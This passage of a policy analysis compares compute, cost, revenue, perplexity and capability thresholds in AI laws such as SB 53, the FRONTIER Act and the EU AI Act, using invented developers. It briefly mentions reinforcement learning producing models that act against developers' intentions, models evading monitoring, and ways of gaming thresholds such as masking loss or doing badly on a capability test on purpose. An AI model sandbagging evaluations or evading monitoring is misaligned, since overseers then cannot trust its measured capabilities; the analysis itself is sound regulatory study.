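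The bill explicitly addresses companies that fine-tune a designated model so that it meets a threshold. A company that started from an undesignated model and made it dangerous would come under the law only after the Secretary designated the modified model.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical body within the Commerce Department, to write a definition based on the capabilities that create catastrophic risks. The body would consult companies and update the definition regularly. It is probably better placed than a cabinet secretary to choose tests, but the companies that the definition will cover could use the consultation to shape it in their favour.

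The Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition to cover a relatively small number of models, which may conflict with basing it on danger. If fifty companies can one day build a model that helps make a biological weapon, a definition based on that danger will have to cover all fifty models. A definition that compares models with the best available, like the EU's, keeps the number down, but it can release a model from the rules because a better one has appeared, even though the older model is still just as useful to a terrorist.

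A fixed pass mark therefore makes more sense for weapons. The case is less clear for cyberattacks, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older model would exploit.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable their models may become. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea they took from an essay that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier. These limits would restrict what companies build, but like a capability trigger, they need a measure and a threshold.

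To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model real text and records the probability the model assigns to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 on OpenAI's test gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

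This is a single number that costs little to produce and is available as soon as pretraining ends. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in data and methods, so it would detect an efficient model like Magic's. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for roughly this reason.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit by itself. One objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, extends the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 to four models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index:

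| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

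Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

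A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a developer trained its model to rate one token in every hundred as a thousand times less likely than it otherwise would. The loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(1,000), or about 0.07, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to recover hidden abilities. They are less sure about honest changes that happen to raise a model's perplexity, such as training it to predict several tokens at once.

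Setting the limit is harder, because nobody can say in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki himself lists this gap between loss and any practical evaluation among the proposal's weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. This doesn't trouble Larsen and colleagues, who want companies to slow down immediately and would be content to set the limit near today's best models. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about present risks and would justify a limit on almost any measure of progress.

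They do worry that, while a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or stole those methods, could then advance very quickly. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised a similar concern.

Pachocki's essay does not name anyone to judge whether a laboratory has reached a limit. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code and acknowledges that the sample was small. Anthropic's curve comes from different data, so a limit of 0.80 would mean different things at the two companies. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they think such a party could build a shared test fairly easily.

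Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence for that. It measured 19 open models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, correcting for differences in how they split text into tokens. The three sets of results agreed closely. For closed models, though, the laboratories would have to let the third party run the test.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as one measure and also tracking a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

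### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company treats as met if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

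To apply the observed version of the test, Anthropic would have to know how much faster progress had become and how much of the change was due to AI. The causes are in dispute. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got a late boost from reinforcement learning, the pace of progress could have doubled with little help from AI systems doing research, so the doubling alone would not show that the threshold had been met. With a forecast, a company does not have to settle the causes, and it can prepare before the more capable models exist. A forecast is also harder to manipulate with a single poor test result.

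A forecast suits a voluntary policy better than a law. Anthropic can act on its own expectations without justifying them to anyone. A regulator that imposed expensive duties based on a forecast would have to convince a court that a model nobody had built yet would probably be dangerous. The company opposing it would have better information and an incentive to predict slower progress. Legislators could limit the problem by basing the forecast on a published trend, such as a capability index that has risen for several years, but a trend can change within months.

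Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected most of the evidence and decided when the threshold had been met. METR could say publicly that the August report was wrong, and its criticism may have hastened the declaration, though the timing could be a coincidence. But METR could not declare the threshold met. It could examine the internal data only because Anthropic agreed to share them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence might help other developers move faster.

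A law could give an outside evaluator more authority, for example by having its finding trigger the duties unless the regulator overruled it within a month. The evaluator would then need a right to the data, and the company would need a way to appeal. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose the measurements instead of checking the ones a company has selected. That would have mattered in August, when Anthropic alone decided how to measure its own acceleration.

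## Which tests stay informative if pretraining stalls: four developers compared

Capability evaluations come closest to measuring danger, but the results arrive late and companies can dispute them, so legislators will probably keep using cheaper tests as well. A test is informative if risky models or developers pass it much more often than others do. If 90 percent of risky models and 85 percent of harmless ones pass a test, a regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

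### The arithmetic of combined tests

Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute test catches 70 percent of risky models and 10 percent of harmless ones, while a test of company size catches 80 percent of risky models and 20 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group, so knowing whether one test caught a risky model doesn't help predict whether the other will, and the same is true for harmless models.

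A law that requires both tests then catches 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, of risky models and 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, of harmless ones. A law that accepts either test misses only the models that meet neither test. These are 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of risky models and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of harmless ones, so the law catches 94 percent of risky models and 28 percent of harmless ones.

With 20 risky models and 200 harmless ones, a law that applied only to models meeting both tests would cover about 11 risky and 4 harmless models. A law that applied to models meeting either test would cover about 19 risky and 56 harmless ones. Legislators who want to put government evaluators inside companies might reasonably require both tests. If they only want a short notification, 56 unnecessary ones may be acceptable for the sake of finding eight more risky models.

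Real tests overlap. Companies with high revenue can buy more chips, so a developer that passes a compute test is more likely to pass a revenue test as well. In the most extreme case, every model that passes the compute test also passes the size test:

| Rule | Risky models caught | Other models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests, independent | 56% | 2% |
| Both tests, complete overlap | 70% | 10% |
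| Either test, independent | 94% | 28% |
| Either test, complete overlap | 80% | 20% |

If every developer that meets the compute test also meets the size test, requiring both gives the same result as using compute alone, and accepting either gives the same result as using size alone. Compute and revenue overlap only partly. To cover more of the risky models, legislators need to add a test that catches the ones compute misses. Revenue is a poor choice if those models come from efficient start-ups, because such companies fall below both thresholds.

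A stall would make the compute test worse. If it caught only 30 percent of risky models and nothing else changed, a law requiring both independent tests would catch 24 percent, down from 56. A law accepting either would still catch 86 percent, down from 94. Even with a better size test, the law requiring both could never catch more than the 30 percent that the compute test catches. It would probably miss even more as the overlap between the two tests shrank, since a company with billions in sales might train its best model with less compute than before.

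### Four invented developers under five laws

The following developers are also invented. All of them offer general-purpose models in the United States and the EU.

- A is a leading laboratory. It trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $170 million, earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years.
- B is a well-funded laboratory with few customers. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $110 million. B has earned $20 million in total and has spent $1.5 billion in three years.
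- C distilled a capable model from another company's frontier model, using 5 × 10^24 operations at a cost of $7 million. It earns $300 million a year and has 40,000 business users in the EU.
- D is a huge company from another industry. It trained a weak model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $60 million, earns $100 billion a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years.

A, B and D pay about $55 million per 10^26 operations, roughly what it would cost to run 8-bit calculations on Nvidia B200 chips at $3.60 per chip-hour. C pays more per operation because it rents H100s and uses the older 16-bit format.

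The table treats every law as if it were in force, although Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York has replaced the original RAISE Act, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Covered | All duties | All duties (very large) | Stricter class |
| B | Covered | Covered | Basic duties | Basic duties | Stricter class |
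| C | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| D | Not covered | Not covered | All duties | Most duties (large) | Stricter class, unless the Commission accepts D's objections |

New York's current law gives the same results as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but none of the four developers is a university.

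All five laws cover A, which is also in the top level of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* expects that level to contain roughly five companies.

B's results depend on whether the law tests cost or revenue. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated it like A, because B's model cost more than $100 million and neither bill had a revenue test. B's cost was only slightly above that threshold, so a 10 percent fall in computing prices would have taken it out of both. Under SB 53, its sales are far too low for the upper tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, it has spent $500 million more than the large-developer threshold requires but is $30 million short on revenue. If B sold a little over $30 million more in software, it would have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor and register, even though its model had not changed.

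The difference is larger than the table suggests if B uses its model mainly for its own research. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) counts most internal use as deployment, so B would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards before using the model for its own work. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the California bill, has a similar provision. Under only the basic duties of SB 53, B would not have to assess the risks of internal use.

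For D, the same tests give the opposite results. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have left it out because its model cost only $60 million. SB 53 imposes every duty on D because of its revenue, almost all of which comes from its other business. The FRONTIER Act's spending test does better because it keeps D out of the top level, but D still has to pay for an annual audit of its weak model. In the EU, D can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Its benchmark results would support that argument, but the model is 11 times over the EU threshold, and the Commission considers the size of the excess.

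C's model would have counted as a frontier model under the original RAISE Act because it cost more than $5 million to distill. This assumes that its abilities were similar to the larger model's and that the larger model passed the compute and cost tests. C would still have had no duties under the Act, because it had not spent $100 million on frontier models. SB 1047 covered copies of large models, including lightly fine-tuned ones, but a distilled model is not a copy because it is a new model.

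In the EU, C has four times the number of business users needed to be presumed to have a high impact on the market. This satisfies only one of the criteria for designation, so C stays under the ordinary rules until the Commission decides otherwise. C could also choose to sign the safety commitments in the EU's code of practice, which are open to providers outside the stricter class.

C's compute is less certain than its revenue. SB 53 leaves open whether a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines exclude that compute, but they include compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. If C had a 300-billion-parameter model generate 10 trillion tokens, this would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter for each token. Adding the 5 × 10^24 in the example would bring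 C to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The comparison assumes that C's 5 × 10^24 already includes all the compute that counts.

If A, B and C are risky and D is not, the two cost-based bills do surprisingly well, classifying three of the four developers correctly. This is partly luck, because B's cost is just over $100 million and D's is below that. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give the weak model's developer more duties than they give B.

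### Why an added test cannot bring C in

As long as none of its models used more than 10^26 operations, C would have no obligations under SB 53 even if its revenue rose from $300 million to $30 billion, and none under the FRONTIER Act even if it spent $20 billion on AI development. In all the American laws and bills compared here except the original RAISE Act, revenue, spending and training cost matter only after a model meets the compute test. The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models that did not meet the test, but only if their developer had already spent $100 million training frontier models.

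A test that applies only above a compute threshold can exempt developers from the heavier duties, but it cannot extend those duties to a developer whose models all fall below the threshold. The EU's power of designation, however, is a separate route into the stricter class, so the Commission could use it for C's model or one trained with even less compute.

Applying a revenue or spending test only to developers that have already met the compute threshold helps American legislators spare small companies. But it means they cannot claim that the added tests would keep the law effective if pretraining stalls.

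SB 53 would still not cover C if it applied to every developer that passed either the compute test or the $500 million revenue test, because C is too small to pass either. Only a test of capability or user reach would identify C, and the EU's designation criteria include both.

Lowering the threshold would help, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would not let officials do so. That restriction is hard to reconcile with another part of the bill, which requires a Commerce Department official to set thresholds that "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", taking better algorithms and hardware into account, and to review them at least every two years. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also refers to algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, but it lets the European Commission raise or lower the threshold.

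The EU's advantage is still mostly theoretical, because the Commission has not publicly designated any model below 10^25 operations. The Commission's small evaluation unit could overlook a company like C, although C's 40,000 business users make it easier to notice than a laboratory with none.

### The next generation of models

If pretraining stalls, these results would change when the four developers train their next models. The following examples assume that they train from scratch, that the price of computing has halved, and that revenue stays the same.

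In the post-training case, A, B and D use a tenth of their previous pretraining compute and an equal amount of compute for reinforcement learning, while C adds 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. In the inference case, all four use the same training compute as before, but their models reason for much longer. In the efficiency case, better methods let them train with one-fortieth of the compute, close to the improvement Patel and Han measured in small models between 2019 and 2025. In the case where capability levels off, training compute stays the same and the companies cut their AI development spending by 45 percent because research brings smaller returns.

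The table shows which of the new models would bring duties:

| What changes | Training compute (A, B, C, D) | SB 1047 and original RAISE Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU stricter class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth moves to post-training | 6 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 7 × 10^24, 2.2 × 10^25 | None | None | None | A, B, D; C by designation |
| Growth moves to inference | Same as before | None | A and D in full, B basic | A very large, D large, B basic | A, B, D; C by designation |
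| Models need less compute | 7.5 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24, 1.3 × 10^23, 2.8 × 10^24 | None | None | None | Any of the four, but only by designation or if its capabilities qualify |
| Capability levels off | Same as before | None | A and D in full, B basic | A and D large, B basic | A, B, D; C by designation |

The cost-based bills fail in every row. Even A's model, which cost $170 million in the previous generation, now costs $85 million with the same compute. These bills' good results in the first comparison lasted one generation.

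SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would probably do better than the post-training row suggests. Both count reinforcement learning, so developers could pass 10^26 operations again by increasing it by a factor of about 2.3 for A, four for B and about eight for D. If developers expanded reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, as in the estimate that Epoch AI cites, all three would be covered again within four months. They would also stay covered if they added reinforcement learning to their old base models, because both laws count the original run.

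The EU does better in that row mainly because its compute threshold is ten times lower than California's. Designation matters only for C. If California had set its threshold at 10^25 operations, SB 53 would have covered A, B and D too, with no change to its structure.

In the inference row, A, B and D still meet the compute test, but only because they kept using large training runs. If longer inference replaced 99 percent of the training compute, as in the hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, A's next model would take 3 × 10^24 operations to train, below both the American and the EU thresholds.

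The gate weakens the laws most in the efficiency row. A still earns $20 billion a year and spends billions on development, but the American laws give it no duties for its new model. If either a large training run or $1 billion in spending had been enough to trigger the FRONTIER Act, it would have covered A, B and D. If either compute or revenue had been enough to trigger SB 53, it would have covered A and D. Both laws would also need to apply their duties to a developer's less compute-intensive models, as an earlier draft of SB 53 did. Otherwise they would cover the company, but the safety framework would not apply to any of its models.

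A would probably not cut its training compute by a factor of 40 in practice, because it could use the better methods to train a much stronger model with the same chips. B is more likely to cut, because it has no customers to pay for another large run, and a new competitor might start with little compute. The row is therefore more accurate for followers than for leaders.

If pretraining stalls, the main change under the FRONTIER Act is that developer A drops out of the top level, because its three-year spending falls from $15 billion to $8.25 billion. A would no longer need a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Its model would be just as dangerous as the previous one, so this looks like a mistake, unless the government had by then learned enough about such models to need less outside assessment.

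On a plateau, D would also lose its argument in the EU that its model is not among the most advanced, because it would catch up with models that have stopped improving. C may catch up too, so the stricter class would grow. Some of that growth would be justified, because a standard based on the best models would bring in newcomers whose models could do the same harm as A's.

### How the tests rank in each case

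The tests below are ranked by how well each would separate risky models or developers from others if a law used it alone, without a compute gate. The ranking ignores each test's cost and timing. It is a judgment based on the mechanisms and the four examples, since nobody has measured these tests against real catastrophic risks.

| Case | Most informative to least informative |
|---|---|
| Growth moves to post-training | Capability, development spending, compute, revenue, user reach, training cost |
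| Growth moves to inference | Capability, revenue, development spending, user reach, compute, training cost |
| Models need less compute | Capability, user reach, revenue, development spending, compute, training cost |
| Capability levels off | Capability, compute, user reach, revenue, development spending, training cost |

The capability test ranks first in every case because it is the only one that measures what the model can do. This ranking assumes that evaluators test for the right dangers and give the model enough time to reason. If they don't allow generous reasoning time, the capability test could rank below the revenue test in the inference case.

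Development spending stays informative when growth moves to post-training, since a company has to pay for reinforcement learning just as it pays for pretraining. It is less informative when developers need less compute, because an efficient company may spend little overall. User reach and revenue are better tests in that case, because a good model tends to attract customers however cheaply it was trained. C's 40,000 business users and $300 million in revenue are much better evidence of its importance than its $7 million training run. User reach and revenue are nearly useless for a laboratory that keeps its best model in-house, and spending should rank above them there.

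Compute regains some of its value as a test if pretraining plateaus, because the same number of operations then produces roughly the same ability from year to year. Training cost remains the least informative test because it depends on compute and also falls with chip prices. Legislators could improve a cost threshold by lowering it every year, but they might as well use a compute threshold directly.

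### Timing, gaming, danger and burden

A test also has to work as a legal rule. Only the compute and money tests give a result early enough to trigger duties that apply from the start of training, such as cybersecurity. The Commission could count C's 40,000 business users only after they had come to depend on the model.

Growth in inference creates another timing problem for capability tests. A model that failed a test at release may pass it a year later without being retrained, if people can then buy ten times as much computation to run it. A regulator would have to repeat the evaluation without a new training run to prompt it.

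All of these tests can be gamed. For compute, much of the opportunity comes from what developers may leave out of the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two existing sets of public accounting guidelines, one from an industry group and the other in the Commission's draft. The Commission's final version is detailed, but it creates some odd incentives. A provider that builds on an existing model's weights has to count the compute used to train them, but not if it distills the same model instead. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would therefore prefer to distill.

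The guidelines also exclude the computation used to generate publicly accessible training data, because it may be impossible to distinguish such data from the rest of the internet. In the earlier example, private data took C's total to 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If C published the data, its total would fall to 5 × 10^24, well below the threshold, with no change to the model. But publishing would give C's competitors a valuable data set, so C might choose not to.

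The European Commission accepts compute figures accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent guidance, so a Californian developer close to 10^26 has to settle these questions for itself.

Revenue is harder to falsify, but B could keep its revenue low by giving its model away or using it only internally. A company could also divide its shared costs to keep its development spending low, or deliberately do badly on a capability test. User reach may be the hardest of the commercial tests to manipulate without giving up business, at least for a model that people use through the developer's own service. User reach is easy to manipulate for downloadable models, because the developer can stop asking people to register.

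Among the four developers, company finances are only loosely related to danger. D has by far the highest revenue and the weakest model. C has the smallest training budget and a model that may be close to the frontier. Financial tests are better for identifying who can afford to comply, so they suit a rule that sets how much work developers must do once they have been classed as risky under another test.

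The burden on small companies includes finding out whether the law applies to them. This is quick with a compute test, but for a capability test they might have to hire evaluators. Under a designation system they need to do little until the regulator contacts them, but they cannot be sure that it will not designate them.

Fines can also take a larger share of revenue from companies with few sales. The original RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, which is half of B's total revenue to date, and $30 million for later ones. The EU's limit is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, so it would be €15 million for B and about $3 billion for D. But B has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money, so protecting it with a revenue test is generous. A company with both low revenue and low spending has a much better claim to lighter duties.

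### Whether a broad compute gate would be enough

Someone could accept most of this and still want to keep the compute gate, provided it counts all training. In the post-training case, a broad count recovers quickly. In the inference and plateau cases, it still covers the developers with the largest runs. When models need less compute, the leaders will probably use the savings to build something better, as A might. The first model with a new dangerous ability would then still come from a developer above the gate, and governments would have some time to prepare before a company like C could copy it.

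*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, describes work by Erben and colleagues as the most technically detailed defence of training thresholds. Erben and colleagues propose a framework for defining, measuring and updating the EU's threshold, but they limit it to training and leave enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. Pistillo and colleagues also see thresholds as a practical tool, but want them paired with capability evaluations and post-release monitoring. Neither group seems to be defending a compute threshold that other evidence cannot override. Ansari calls compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong, because a law could start from company spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, or from a regulator's designation.

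The weak point in the case for the gate is its assumption that leading models will stay above it. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models is hard to reconcile with that assumption. If Anthropic's compute figures include post-training, models like A's have already fallen below the American gate, even without a general stall in pretraining.

Others may also catch up soon, since Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber capability. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after the official published it, and it could only be higher than the current one. A government might learn a great deal from A's safety reports in that time and still have no power to require anything from C.

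A legislature could lower the compute threshold instead. To cover C's current model, the threshold would have to be below 5 × 10^24 operations, or about $7 million worth of computing at $2 per H100-hour. This would bring in many older and weaker models, but that might be acceptable if developers at that level only had to notify the government and run a cheap screening test. The approach would stop working if efficiency kept improving. C's next model in the efficiency case takes only 1.3 × 10^23 operations, barely above the figure that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every other general-purpose model on the market, and exceeding it would be almost no indication of whether a model was dangerous.
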